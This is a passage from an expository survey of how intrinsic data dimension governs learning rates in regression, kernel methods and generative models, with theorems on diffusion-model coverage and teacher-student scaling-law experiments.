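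The result also holds for data near a manifold, as long as the data's distance from it is small compared with h. This condition is weaker than the one for nearest-sample distances, because h is larger than the gaps between samples.

Nearest-neighbour regression does not need an estimate of d. It averages the labels of the k samples closest to x, so the variance is about σ²/k. The k-th neighbour is about (k/n)^(1/d) away, which limits the bias. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) shows that for a Lipschitz target the best k gives a squared error of order n^(-2/(2+d)), the minimax rate for s = 1.

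That k is of order n^(2/(2+d)), or about 100 for a million samples at d = 4. With D = 3,072 in place of d, the formula gives k = 1, which averages out none of the noise. Kpotufe's rule instead increases k until the squared distance to the k-th neighbour, which anyone can measure without knowing d, exceeds a noise term proportional to 1/k. This comes close to the minimax rate at every x, even if the data lie on several manifolds of different dimension, because the rule adapts to the dimension near x. On the wound thread, it would adapt to a dimension of 1 once there were enough samples.

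Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that ReLU networks can reach an error rate of n^(-2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithms. Here d is the Minkowski dimension, the exponent in the covering number. It applies to sets that are not manifolds, such as the Koch curve, a fractal of dimension 1.26. Their construction covers the data with small cubes and gives each cube a sub-network that approximates the target's Taylor polynomial there and fades to zero outside. About h^(-d) cubes of side h are enough, so a network with W parameters can reach an error of order W^(-s/d).

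Balancing this error against the noise gives a network with about n^(d/(2s+d)) parameters, which corresponds to the same h as in local polynomial regression. Choosing the size this way requires knowing both d and s, though in practice people can compare sizes on held-out data. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) notes that network constructions based on a manifold's local coordinates also require this knowledge, and instead uses nearest-neighbour distances, which reflect d automatically. Havrilla and Liao have proved a related theorem for transformers, the networks behind language models.

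Although D drops out of the exponent in all these results, it can still affect how much data a guarantee requires. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves that nearest-neighbour regression reaches the rate set by d at every point of a manifold simultaneously, but only when the number of neighbours k is at least 256 D log²(4/δ) log n, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 32 by 32 colour images and δ = 0.05, k must be at least about 300 million. In Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem, the upper bound on the constant multiplying the network size includes a factor of D^d, which is about 10^38 for handwritten digits with D = 784 and d = 13. These theorems therefore explain the slope of a learning curve better than they predict the error at a realistic sample size.

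### The kernel version

Kernel methods provide another way to relate loss to dimension. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method makes a prediction for a new input by taking a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods under some training conditions.

Any such kernel breaks down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ_i that measures how strongly the kernel represents it. Bahri and colleagues take the target to be a random function in which the coefficient of each pattern has variance λ_i. Roughly, n noise-free samples determine the n strongest patterns, and the loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. If λ_i is proportional to i^(-1-α), that sum is proportional to n^(-α), so α is also the scaling exponent of the loss.

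The intrinsic dimension limits how slowly the eigenvalues can fall. On a d-dimensional torus, which is a cube with opposite faces joined, the patterns are waves with a whole-number frequency in each of the d directions. About ω^d of them have frequencies up to ω, so the i-th wave has a frequency of about i^(1/d). If the kernel has t derivatives, the eigenvalue at frequency ω is at most of order ω^(-d-t), or i^(-1-t/d) in terms of i. The same bound holds for kernels on other d-dimensional spaces, and Weyl's law gives the corresponding count of frequencies on curved manifolds.

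If the eigenvalues fall as slowly as the bound allows, the loss exponent is t/d. Bahri and colleagues expect this slow decay for generic kernels, but the eigenvalues of particular kernels can fall faster. The exponent t/d agrees with the noise-free exponent 2s/d, because a random function of this kind has roughly t/2 derivatives.

They also tested the link between eigenvalues and loss, using kernels from randomly initialized networks on images of handwritten digits. The loss exponents matched the eigenvalue exponents. But the targets were random functions of the kind the theory assumes, and real labels can depend more on different patterns.

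### Simple targets and small models

A minimax rate describes the hardest function in a class, and many functions are much easier to learn. For example, a target on a 20-dimensional space might be a sum of 20 functions, each of a single coordinate. For s = 2, its squared error can fall with an exponent of 0.8, the value for d = 1, compared with 0.17 for the hardest target in 20 dimensions. Nakada and Imaizumi list similar results for functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs and for hierarchies of such functions. They think real targets are unlikely to have such specific forms, but a target with only some structure of this kind could still be easier to learn than d and s suggest. The speed of a learning curve is therefore not enough to establish whether the intrinsic dimension is high or low.

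Prediction error also depends on the size of the model. Bahri and colleagues distinguish a resolution-limited regime, in which more data or parameters let the model divide the manifold more finely, from a variance-limited regime, in which the loss is already close to a limit set by whichever of the two is not being increased.

| What increases | What stays fixed | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
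| Training samples | A model much larger than the dataset | Resolution-limited | Proportional to 1/d |
| Parameters | A practically unlimited dataset | Resolution-limited | Proportional to 1/d |
| Training samples | A model much smaller than the dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width of the network | A small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |

The 1/d law for parameters comes from the same argument as the law for samples. If a model with P parameters can match the target at about P points, its loss is at most of order P^(-1/d).

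In the variance-limited regime, a small network trained on more and more data approaches the best predictor that a network of its size can represent. With n training examples, the training loss differs from its infinite-data value by random fluctuations with a variance of order 1/n. If training responds smoothly to these fluctuations, the excess test loss is also of order 1/n. Bahri and colleagues trained networks of about a thousand parameters on much larger datasets and found exponents close to 1 across several architectures, datasets and loss functions. They also found exponents close to 1 for width, using about 100 training examples and networks up to 11,585 units wide.

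This exponent of 1 is the same for every d. It applies only to the excess over the limit, so the total loss soon stops improving unless the model grows as well. Interpreting this slope as 4/d would make the data seem four-dimensional regardless of their true dimension.

### What training finds

Training may not find a network that achieves a good rate, even if one exists. Nakada and Imaizumi's result applies to the network with the lowest training loss among all networks of the chosen size. Finding that network is a non-convex problem, and they explicitly set its difficulty aside. Bahri and colleagues assume that training produces a model that fits every sample and is not too steep between them.

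In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) study a local minimum instead of the global one, which is closer to what gradient descent can be expected to find. For regression with a penalty on large parameters, they bound the gap between training and test error by about √(d_eff/n). The effective number of parameters, d_eff, depends on how the trained network's predictions respond to small parameter changes. If these responses vary gradually over each of a few pieces of a d-dimensional manifold, d_eff has a bound that depends on d instead of the number of parameters.

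The result still assumes a local minimum and does not analyze how the optimizer reaches it. Its test error is also measured on new labels for the same n inputs, so the result bounds how much the network fits the noise but not the network's error between samples.

### Inputs off the manifold

All these error rates are averages over new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. They do not cover adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The alteration can point in any of D directions, and D - d of them lead off the manifold. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial examples leave the manifold, and argued that those constructed to stay on it are ordinary generalization errors. More coverage should reduce these ordinary errors, but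 the geometry is different off the manifold.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, compare covering a manifold with covering the tube of all points within some distance of it. A flat square of side 10 needs at most 64 balls of radius 1, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. The tube of radius 1 around the square has the same dimension, D, as the surrounding space. Their lower bound for covering this tube with balls of radius 1 is 48 balls when D is 3 and about 49,000 when D is 3,072. For a flat piece of dimension d, the number of balls needed to cover the tube grows at least as fast as (D - d)^(d/2).

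This is because in high dimensions, nearly all the tube's volume is close to its outer surface. A point there is almost a full unit away from the square, so a ball of radius 1 reaches it only if the ball's centre is almost directly beneath it. For any fixed number of samples, the share of the tube that the balls cover goes to zero as D - d grows.

This problem arises when a model is reliable only within a distance ε of each training example and an attacker can also move inputs by ε. It largely disappears if the model is reliable slightly beyond ε. In the example, balls of radius √2 around the same 64 points would cover nearly all of the tube, whatever D is.

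Nearest-neighbour classification is reliable farther from the data manifold, because the region closest to a given sample extends a long way off the manifold. Suppose two classes lie on separate manifolds, each at least a distance a from the surface halfway between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the nearest-neighbour rule correctly classifies every input within ε of the manifolds if each point on them has a sample of its own class within 2(a - ε). The number of samples needed depends on the intrinsic dimension d and not on the ambient dimension D.

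## What theory says about models that generate data

### Filling the gaps between samples

The simplest generative model stores its n training examples and returns one of them at random, so its output is realistic but never new. Its W1 distance from the true distribution shrinks only as n^(-1/d), the same rate as for the training sample itself. A model can do better if the true density changes gradually along the manifold, because the number of samples around a gap then indicates how much probability belongs in the gap, and the model can generate new points there.

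Suppose the model spreads each sample over a region of width h on the manifold. In the proof for the raw sample, correcting the random imbalances between cells of width ε cost about ε^(1-d/2)/√n, so for d > 2 the smallest cells contributed most of the error. Spreading the samples removes the imbalances at widths below h and leaves a total of about h^(1-d/2)/√n. But it also blurs the density. With suitable weights, the blurred version of a density of smoothness s is off by about h^s, and correcting it means moving that much probability over a distance of about h. Altogether,

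W1 ≈ h^(s+1) + h^(1-d/2)/√n

The two terms are equal when h = n^(-1/(d+2s)), which is also the order of the best radius for regression with noisy labels. The error is then of order n^(-(s+1)/(d+2s)).

| Estimate at d = 20 | Exponent | Data needed to halve W1 | Samples needed to overtake the raw sample, if the constant is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 0.05 | about a million times | – |
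| Smoothed, s = 1 | 0.09 | 2,048 times | about 3 × 10^24 |
| Smoothed, s = 4 | 0.18 | 49 times | about 60 million |
| Smoothed, in the limit of infinite s | 0.50 | 4 times | about 170 |

The exponent never exceeds 1/2, however smooth the density, because the proportions in n random draws fluctuate by about n^(-1/2), as they did for the two line segments. The last column compares methods whose errors have different constant factors. If the density has only one derivative and the smoothing method's constant is ten times the raw sample's, copying the training data remains more accurate up to about 3 × 10^24 samples.

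### Earlier bounds for adversarial networks

Some of the earlier theory concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which turns random numbers into data, against a second network trained to distinguish the generator's output from the training set. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network estimates the W1 distance between the output and the training set, and the generator is trained to reduce it. Block and colleagues proved that such a generator's error falls as n^(-1/d), apart from the error of the best generator available. This is because the trained generator is at least as close to the sample as the best generator is, so by the triangle inequality, its distance from the true distribution is at most the best generator's distance plus twice the sample's.

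An earlier bound by Chen and colleagues (2020) had an exponent of 1/(D+2), where D is the ambient dimension. Schreuder and colleagues (2020) replaced the ambient dimension with the number of random inputs to the generator, which is often 128 or 256 for image generators. With 128 inputs, halving the error takes about 3 × 10^38 times as much data. Their bound also grows with the steepness of the generator, which can increase exponentially with the number of layers. The bound of Block and colleagues doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the steepness.

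Block and colleagues believe that their rate largely explains the success of Wasserstein GANs. But a generator that reproduced the training set would satisfy the same bound, so the bound cannot explain how a model improves on its sample. Tang and Yang (2022), in *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses*, attribute the inefficiency to training the generator against the raw sample, which ignores the smoothness of the density. They cite two results showing that, for densities that fill the whole space, a generator trained against a smoothed sample reaches the optimal rate.

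### Learning the manifold and learning the density

Tang and Yang extend the optimal rate to distributions on an unknown d-dimensional manifold. A generative model then has to learn both the manifold, which is the support of the distribution, and the density on it. Up to logarithms, the minimax rate for W1 is the slowest of these three:

n^(-1/2), n^(-(s+1)/(d+2s)), n^(-m/d)

The first two would apply even if the manifold were known, and the third comes from having to learn it. The third is never the slowest, because a density on a manifold of smoothness m can have smoothness at most m - 1. (Changing coordinates multiplies the density by a factor built from first derivatives, which have only m - 1 derivatives of their own.) Not knowing the manifold therefore does not worsen the rate in W1.

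The manifold is easier to learn than the density because every sample lies exactly on it. Near any sample, the manifold is the graph of a function that takes d coordinates along the tangent plane and returns the other D - d. The samples are noise-free values of this function, about n^(-1/d) apart, so fitting polynomials to them gives an error of order n^(-m/d). Aamari and Levrard (2019) proved that this is the minimax rate for the largest distance between the true and the fitted manifold. A sample does not give the density at its position, so a model has to estimate the density from the number of samples in a region, and these counts fluctuate.

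At d = 20 and m = 4, halving the error in the manifold takes 32 times as much data, and halving W1 takes about 90 times as much, even for the smoothest density that such a manifold allows (s = 3). At m = 20, doubling the data is enough to halve the error in the manifold but not to halve W1, however smooth the density is.

Noise perpendicular to the manifold removes much of this advantage. Genovese and colleagues proved in 2012 that such noise reduces the minimax exponent to 2/(d+2), so at d = 20, halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data.

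The ranking also depends on using W1. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. For distributions on two parallel sheets, it is 1, its maximum, however close the sheets are, while W1 can be tiny. Tang and Yang give rates for a family of distances that runs from W1 towards total variation. Near the total variation end, the error in the manifold dominates.

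Earlier kernel methods could estimate the density at points known to lie on a manifold, but they could not generate new points because they did not estimate where the manifold was. Tang and Yang build a generator from overlapping patches because no single map from flat coordinates can parametrize a closed surface such as a sphere. The generator picks a patch at random according to its weight, draws a point from that patch's estimated density in d dimensions, and maps the point into the D-dimensional space. It accepts the result with a probability that falls to zero at the edge of the patch, so that overlaps do not count twice. Another version adapts to the data and comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate for many classes of distribution at once.

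### A diffusion model that reaches the optimal rate

*Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (Fu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a diffusion model can also reach the rate n^(-(s+1)/(d+2s)). The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a compact, infinitely smooth manifold that has no edges, positive reach and dimension d > 2. It also assumes that the density has smoothness s and never falls below some positive constant.

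Training selects the network with the lowest denoising loss among networks of limited size. The number of nonzero parameters is of order n^(d/(d+2s)), apart from factors that depend on D and on the manifold, so it grows more slowly than the dataset. Some limit of this kind is necessary because the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss reproduces the training set.

The proof divides the noise levels into two ranges, which meet at σ = n^(-1/(d+2s)). This is the width h of the earlier calculation.

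Above this level, the noise hides details of the manifold that are much smaller than σ. The proof divides the manifold into about σ^(-d) cells of width σ, treats each cell as nearly flat, and adds up the cells' contributions to the score. At σ = h there are about n^(d/(d+2s)) cells, which matches the size of the network. The construction does not need a grid in D dimensions.

Below this level, there would be too many cells, because the sampler keeps denoising until the noise level is about h^(s+1). For d = 20 and s = 1, there would be about n^1.8 cells of that width, far more than the n samples. The network therefore first finds the point on the manifold nearest to the noisy image. Nearly all of the displacement from that point is perpendicular to the manifold and unrelated to the density. The proof then expands the density's effect on the score as a series in the d directions along the manifold.

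The score is a ratio, and the perpendicular noise multiplies both its numerator and its denominator by roughly e^(-(D-d)/2). For 32 by 32 colour images with d = 20, this factor is about 10^(-663), which makes the division numerically difficult, so the proof cancels it before the network divides.

The errors then add up much as they did for spread-out samples. Stopping early leaves noise of about h^(s+1) in every coordinate. The score error contributes about h · h^s at low noise, like the blur, and the fluctuations of the sample contribute about h^(1-d/2)/√n at high noise. All three are of order n^(-(s+1)/(d+2s)), ignoring factors of D.

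The theorem describes an idealized model that uses separate networks for separate ranges of noise, whereas diffusion models normally use one network for all of them. Fu and colleagues also leave open what happens when the data are noisy or the density comes close to zero, how well an optimizer can find the required network, and how much error comes from denoising in a finite number of steps.

### How the bounds depend on the ambient dimension

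As in the regression theorems, the ambient dimension D affects only the factor multiplying the rate. For data in a flat d-dimensional subspace, Oko and colleagues (2023) had already proved a rate with an exponent arbitrarily close to the optimal one. Curved manifolds are harder because the network also has to find the nearest point on them.

Fu and colleagues compare the factor in their result with those in earlier work. In 2024, Tang and Yang proved the optimal exponent for diffusion models on curved manifolds, with a factor exponential in D. That year, Azangulov and colleagues reduced the factor to about √D, but with a slightly smaller exponent. Fu and colleagues recover the optimal exponent with a factor that is a power of D. That power grows with d, and by their formula it is at least 80 when s = 1.

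| Result | Factor | Factor at D = 3,072 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yang (2024) | e^D | about 10^1334 | (s+1)/(d+2s) |
| Azangulov and colleagues (2024) | √D | 55 | slightly less than (s+1)/(d+2s) |
| Fu and colleagues, s = 1 | D^80 or more | 10^279 or more | (s+1)/(d+2s) |

A power of D is not automatically an improvement on an exponential, since D^80 is larger than e^D until D reaches about 500.

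Azangulov and colleagues obtain their small factor by using the data to build a local model of the manifold before they train the network. The model is made of pieces that each span only about log n dimensions, and the network learns the score within these pieces. The remaining √D comes from the end of sampling, where a little noise in each of D coordinates adds up to √D times as much in total. When they convert the construction into a more standard network, a factor of D reappears in their bound on the score. The reduction in the exponent can be arbitrarily small, but even with a reduction of 0.01, halving the error at d = 20 and s = 1 takes about 5,300 times as much data instead of 2,048 times.

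Fu and colleagues give the network no such model of the manifold in advance. It starts from a fixed set of anchor points on the manifold and improves each one in d coordinates by Gauss-Newton steps, a standard method for least-squares problems. It then keeps the result closest to the noisy image. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the same exponent at about the same time by treating the nearest-point map as a general smooth function of D variables. Fu and colleagues calculate that a standard way of doing this takes a number of terms exponential in D. Their own factor stays a power of D only if the manifold's volume, the inverse of its reach and the derivatives that describe its shape grow no faster than a power of D.

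The guarantees are weaker for data with noise around the manifold. Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025) bound the total variation distance by a term that shrinks with sample size n as n^(-m/(6m+2d)), where m is the smoothness of the map that generates the manifold. At d = 20 and m = 2, halving this bound takes about 67 million times as much data, and the bound also includes a factor of D^237.

Such factors determine whether a bound is useful at realistic sample sizes. Fu and colleagues place the data in a cube of side 1, where no two points are more than √D apart, or about 55 for D = 3,072. An upper bound above 55 therefore holds for any two distributions in the cube. For d = 20 and s = 1, their bound falls below 55 only after more than 10^3000 samples, so it gives no useful estimate of the error for any dataset that could exist. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, because the factor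 may be an artefact of the proof.

### Coverage without the right proportions

All these models improve on the raw sample's rate only if the density is smooth. For more general low-dimensional data, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove that diffusion models achieve a rate of roughly n^(-1/d), where d is a broader notion of dimension. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, by Zebang Shen, Ya-Ping Hsieh and Niao He, shows that a model can still cover the manifold more finely than its training data do, as long as it does not have to put the right share of samples in each region. The result requires a smooth manifold, but the density only has to stay between two positive bounds.

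The aim is to explain why diffusion models often produce new images when the learned score is inaccurate, for instance because training stopped early or the network was small. If training were meant to estimate the density, a more accurate score should always be better.

Shen and colleagues say that a model has δ-coverage of the data if there is a constant c > 0, independent of n, such that the model gives every ball of radius δ on the manifold at least c times its true probability. They measure the radius along the manifold, and their full definition also counts generated points slightly off it. This standard is lenient, since with c = 0.01 a model that produces one kind of image a hundred times too rarely still covers the data. But the model may not leave out any ball of radius δ completely.

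The raw sample meets this standard only if every ball of radius δ contains a training example, because the sample assigns probability zero to any ball without one. The smallest possible δ is therefore about the covering radius, which is of order n^(-1/d) up to logarithmic factors.

Smoothing and then projecting makes a finer scale possible. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to points from the true distribution, at a fixed strength that depends on the manifold's reach. Projection moves each noisy point to the nearest point on the manifold. The resulting distribution lies on the same manifold and has no holes, because the noise spreads probability everywhere on it. A model without access to the true distribution or the manifold can only approximate these steps, but both are easier to learn than the density.

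The smoothed distribution is easy to estimate because the noise strength stays fixed as n grows. At any point, the density of the smoothed sample is an average of n independent Gaussian bumps, so its error is of order n^(-1/2) whatever the intrinsic dimension. The theorem measures the difference between the smoothed sample and the smoothed truth by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is roughly quadratic in small errors and so falls as 1/n. But the constant multiplying 1/n contains a factor of 2^(D/2), which is about 10^462 for 32 by 32 colour images. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of the data's radius to the noise strength.

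Projection is easy because the manifold dominates the score at low noise. If x is a noisy point near the manifold and t is the variance of the noise, then

score at x ≈ -(x - nearest point on the manifold)/t + terms that stay bounded

The density appears only in the bounded terms. At any fixed distance from the manifold, the first term grows without limit as t goes to zero, so a network's output can point almost straight at the manifold even if its estimate of the density is quite wrong.

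The sampler that Shen and colleagues analyze removes the high noise by random steps, then follows the learned score deterministically. The second stage acts as an approximate projection. They bound its accuracy in three steps:

| Quantity | Order of the error, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| Distance between the learned and the true manifold | n^(-m/d) |
| Error in the position of the nearest point | n^(-m/(2d)) |
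| Scale δ of the coverage | n^(-m/(4d)) |

The first of these is the minimax rate for the manifold. The first loss of a factor of two is geometric. For a point off the manifold, moving a small distance a along the manifold from its nearest point changes the distance between them by only about a², so shifting the manifold by ε can move the nearest point by about √ε. A similar argument limits how far the sampler can slide along the manifold and introduces another square root.

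The scale n^(-m/(4d)) is finer than the raw sample's n^(-1/d) only if m > 4. At d = 20 and m = 8, halving δ takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with about a million times for the raw sample. At m = 2 it takes about 10^12 times as much, so the guarantee is worse than the one for copying the training set. The paper leaves improving the factor of 4 to future work. If the model could cover the manifold as finely as it can locate it, any m above 1 would be enough to beat the raw sample's scale.

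### What the coverage theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a lot about the learned score. At high noise, the training loss must be close to its minimum. At low noise, the excess loss may grow as 1/t, but the score must belong to a special class. Each score in this class points towards the nearest point of some smooth d-dimensional manifold that passes through all the training examples. Defining the class requires the correct value of d, a lower bound on the reach, limits on the derivatives, and the tangent directions at each example to within 18 degrees.

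The result depends heavily on these conditions. A score that pulls points towards a smooth manifold cannot pull them onto isolated training images, so restricting the class to such scores rules out memorization. Ordinary networks are not restricted in this way. Shen and colleagues call the choice of class "arguably the most important restriction" of their framework, and suggest building networks that satisfy it explicitly.

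The model also covers a blurred version of the true distribution. The blurred density is within constant factors of the true density, but the fixed noise has moved probability from common kinds of data to neighbouring rare ones. With more data, the model approaches this blurred version, so in general its W1 distance from the true distribution does not go to zero. The low-noise assumption would not guarantee the right proportions anyway, because two very different distributions on the same manifold can both satisfy it.

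Fu and colleagues prove that the model they study learns the right proportions if the density is smooth. Shen and colleagues prove that theirs can produce points in every small region of a smooth manifold even if the density is irregular, but it may produce them in the wrong proportions.

### Training curves on rotation matrices

Shen and colleagues trained diffusion models on 5 by 5 rotation matrices to see whether ordinary networks learn the manifold first. Each matrix has 25 entries, but rotations in five dimensions have only ten degrees of freedom, so D = 25 and d = 10. The training sets contained 50 to 1,000 matrices, and the settings ranged from large networks with few examples, a combination that encourages memorization, to smaller networks with more examples.

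In the three plotted regimes, the distance of the generated matrices from the manifold fell quickly, and the learned score soon lined up with the direction to the nearest rotation matrix. Memorization rose later, if training continued long enough. Before it did, there was a period when the models produced matrices that were close to the manifold and mostly new.

A generated matrix counted as memorized if its squared distance to the nearest training example was less than half its squared distance to the second nearest. This test is strict in ten dimensions because the two distances are usually similar. If the training examples were dense, only about 3% of fresh random rotations would meet this criterion by chance.

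The curves support the claim that networks learn the manifold first, and these networks were not built with the special form that the theorem requires. The curves do not test the rate n^(-m/(4d)), because the experiment did not measure δ-coverage. The experiment also used a different sampler from the theorem's, one that takes random steps at every noise level. The rotation matrices form an infinitely smooth manifold, which is the most favourable case for the theory.

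## Experiments in which the dimension is controlled

Experiments can check whether ordinary trained networks follow the exponents in the theorems. Researchers don't know the exact intrinsic dimension d of real data and can't change it while holding everything else fixed, so they generate data from a chosen number of independent inputs.

### Teachers with a chosen number of inputs

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) used a teacher-student design. Their teacher was a network with random weights, 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 600 units. They set all but k of the inputs to zero and drew the other k uniformly from a cube, with k ranging from 2 to 19. They trained student networks of various sizes to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Since the teacher can label any number of inputs, each student trained on fresh examples at every step,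 about 140 million in total.

In this experiment, Sharma and Kaplan varied the number of parameters P, not the number of samples n, because varying n would also have involved overfitting and the choice of regularization. The predicted exponent is 4/d whether P or n varies, because extra parameters let a network divide the manifold more finely, just as extra samples do. Bahri and colleagues show that this parallel is exact for models that are weighted sums of fixed features, but for other networks it is only an analogy. In the exact case, swapping the roles of random features and random training points turns the formula for the loss with few features and unlimited data into the one for few data and unlimited features.

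The estimate of d came from the distances between neighbouring points in the student's last hidden layer, using 12,000 inputs. For both squared error and cross-entropy, 4/α was almost equal to this estimate. It matched the number of active inputs, k, less closely. In the cross-entropy experiments, α was about 5.5/k, so the loss fell faster than an exponent of 4/k predicts.

Sharma and Kaplan suggest two reasons. The estimate of d may be too low, partly because points near the edge of a cube have fewer neighbours. A random teacher may also depend on some of its inputs in too simple a way. To test the second explanation, they generated 5,000 teachers at a time, with up to nine inputs, and kept the one whose output was least like a straight line along each input. With these "vetted" teachers, the factor fell from 5.5 to 4.6.

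The close match is therefore between two properties of the same trained students, which makes it weaker evidence than a match with k would have been. Sharma and Kaplan note that errors in the estimate could even favour the theory. The estimate tends to be low where the manifold has an edge or where data are sparse, and the student can also be less accurate where data are sparse with little penalty.

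The test of the loss function depends less on the estimate of d. The exponent 4/d assumes that the loss is the square of the error. If the loss is instead the p-th power of the error, the exponent should be 2p/d. For a teacher with d of about 7, the predicted exponent is 0.29 at p = 1 and 0.57 at p = 2. The measured exponents followed this formula. A wrong estimate of d would have changed every prediction by the same factor, so it could not have produced the proportionality to p.

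They also calculated how many parameters a student needs to reach a loss of 0.006. This number grew roughly exponentially with d, as the theory predicts. For the teachers with the fewest inputs, the number is an extrapolation, because even the smallest student had a loss below 0.006.

### Targets that are sums

Sharma and Kaplan also tested the prediction that sums of functions are easier to learn than their total dimension suggests. They added the outputs of vetted teachers, each with its own inputs.

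| Target | Active inputs | Measured dimension | 4/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3-input teacher | 3 | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| One 6-input teacher | 6 | 5.31 | 4.9 |
| Sum of two 3-input teachers | 6 | about 6 | about 3 |
| Sum of three 3-input teachers | 9 | about 9 | about 3 |
| Sum of a 3-input and a 6-input teacher | 9 | about 8 | about 5 |

The total dimension is the sum of the dimensions of the functions being added, but 4/α follows the largest of them. A student can learn each function in a separate part of the network and add the results in the last layer, so the hardest function determines the rate. For the sum of three teachers, halving the loss took about 1.7 times as many parameters, whereas it would have taken 4.7 times as many if the total dimension had set the rate.

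This is the strongest of their tests, because the theory predicted in advance that the usual relation between the exponent and the dimension would fail here. That failure also means that 4/α is at best a lower limit on d. The student networks were not told which inputs belonged together, so they learned the structure through ordinary training, at least when data were unlimited.

### Varying the number of samples

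Bahri and colleagues used the same design but varied the size of the training set. Their inputs came from cubes of 2 to 9 dimensions, and the students had two hidden layers of 192 units, twice the width of the teachers. They repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. The exponents were again close to 4/d. Here d was the number of inputs, so the result does not depend on estimating the dimension inside the students.

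Another experiment compared the outputs of the teacher and four students along a straight line between two training points in a four-dimensional input space. The students had the same initial weights but training sets of different sizes. All of them roughly matched the teacher at both ends of the line, and the students with more data matched it better in between. This supports the assumption that the error comes from the gaps between samples.

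The teachers' labels contain no noise, so these experiments test only the noise-free exponent. With d = 4 and s = 2, halving the squared error would take four times as much data at the minimax rate for noisy labels, compared with twice as much at the noise-free rate.

High dimensions are harder to test because the exponents become small and similar. A hundred times as much data reduces the loss by 60% if d = 20 and by 46% if d = 30. A small bend in the curve could hide this difference.

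### Targets from physics and arithmetic

Particle physics offers more realistic targets than random teachers, which are smooth functions with no particular structure, and d is still known. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the squared amplitude of a particle collision from the momenta of the particles. The squared amplitude determines how likely each outcome is. A collision that produces f particles has 3f - 4 degrees of freedom, so d is 2, 5, 8 or 11 for two, three, four or five particles. The labels are nearly free of noise, and the training sets ranged from 10 to a million examples.

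Across eleven kinds of collision, the exponent depended mostly on the number of particles produced and fell as that number rose, but it was often well above 4/d.

| Collision | d | 4/d | Measured exponent | d inferred from 4/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two quarks producing two top quarks and a Higgs boson | 5 | 0.8 | 1.93 | 2.1 |
| Two gluons producing two photons and two gluons | 8 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 4.3 |

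Bahl and colleagues expected 4/d to be a lower bound on the exponent, since a network can fit a smooth target's curvature as well as its slope. Under the noise-free formula 2s/d, the networks behaved as if they could use about five derivatives in the first case and four in the second. For the second collision, extrapolating from two short training runs correctly gave about 17,000 as the number of examples needed to bring the loss down to 0.001. Using 4/d instead of the measured exponent gave 560,000.

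The exceptions were collisions that produce only two particles, where the exponents fell below the bound of 4/2 = 2. Bahl and colleagues suggest that this happens because the amplitude rises sharply when particles continue almost straight forward or backward. A piecewise linear function fits these peaks poorly, and with only two degrees of freedom, a larger share of the data lies close to them. Among the two-particle collisions, the one with the stronger peaks had the lower exponent. A known dimension therefore gives a useful prediction only if the target is about as smooth as the theory assumes.

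Some targets have no suitable manifold. One example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The inputs are separate pairs of whole numbers, with nothing in between to interpolate. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) reports that an estimator can still return a plausible dimension for such data if they are slightly perturbed. A fitted power law also looked stable for a clock of one size, but its exponent changed by about half between sizes, which the manifold argument gives no reason to expect.

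### Changing the labels or the pixels of real images

Bahri and colleagues also altered real image datasets and measured the exponent. They merged the classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into broader categories, which changes the labels but not the images. The number of categories affected how well the networks performed but had no visible effect on the exponent. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, they kept the labels and added Gaussian noise to the pixels. The exponent changed strongly with the amount of noise.

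They take this to suggest that networks mainly learn the shape of the input data, whatever the classification task. But merging classes changes the target only mildly. It removes some of the boundaries between classes and leaves the others where they were, so the function near the remaining boundaries is as hard to learn as before. Sharma and Kaplan's sums show that a larger change to the target can matter a great deal. The last two sums in their table take the same kind of input, nine numbers drawn from a cube, yet 4/α is about 3 for one and about 5 for the other.

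Adding noise does not isolate the effect of dimension either. Independent noise in every pixel makes the data D-dimensional at fine scales, but it hides details that identify the object. This raises the lowest loss that any network can reach, so the loss curve can level off early and look like a power law with a smaller exponent.

The exponent also depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent increased with the network's width up to a certain width, then stopped changing. Depth had less effect. An exponent measured with a narrow network may therefore reflect the network's limits as well as the data's dimension.

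### Images from a generator

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tried to control the dimension of realistic images. They used BigGAN, which generates each image from 128 random numbers. If all but 16 of these numbers are fixed at zero, the set of generated images has dimension at most 16, because the generator's operations cannot increase dimension.

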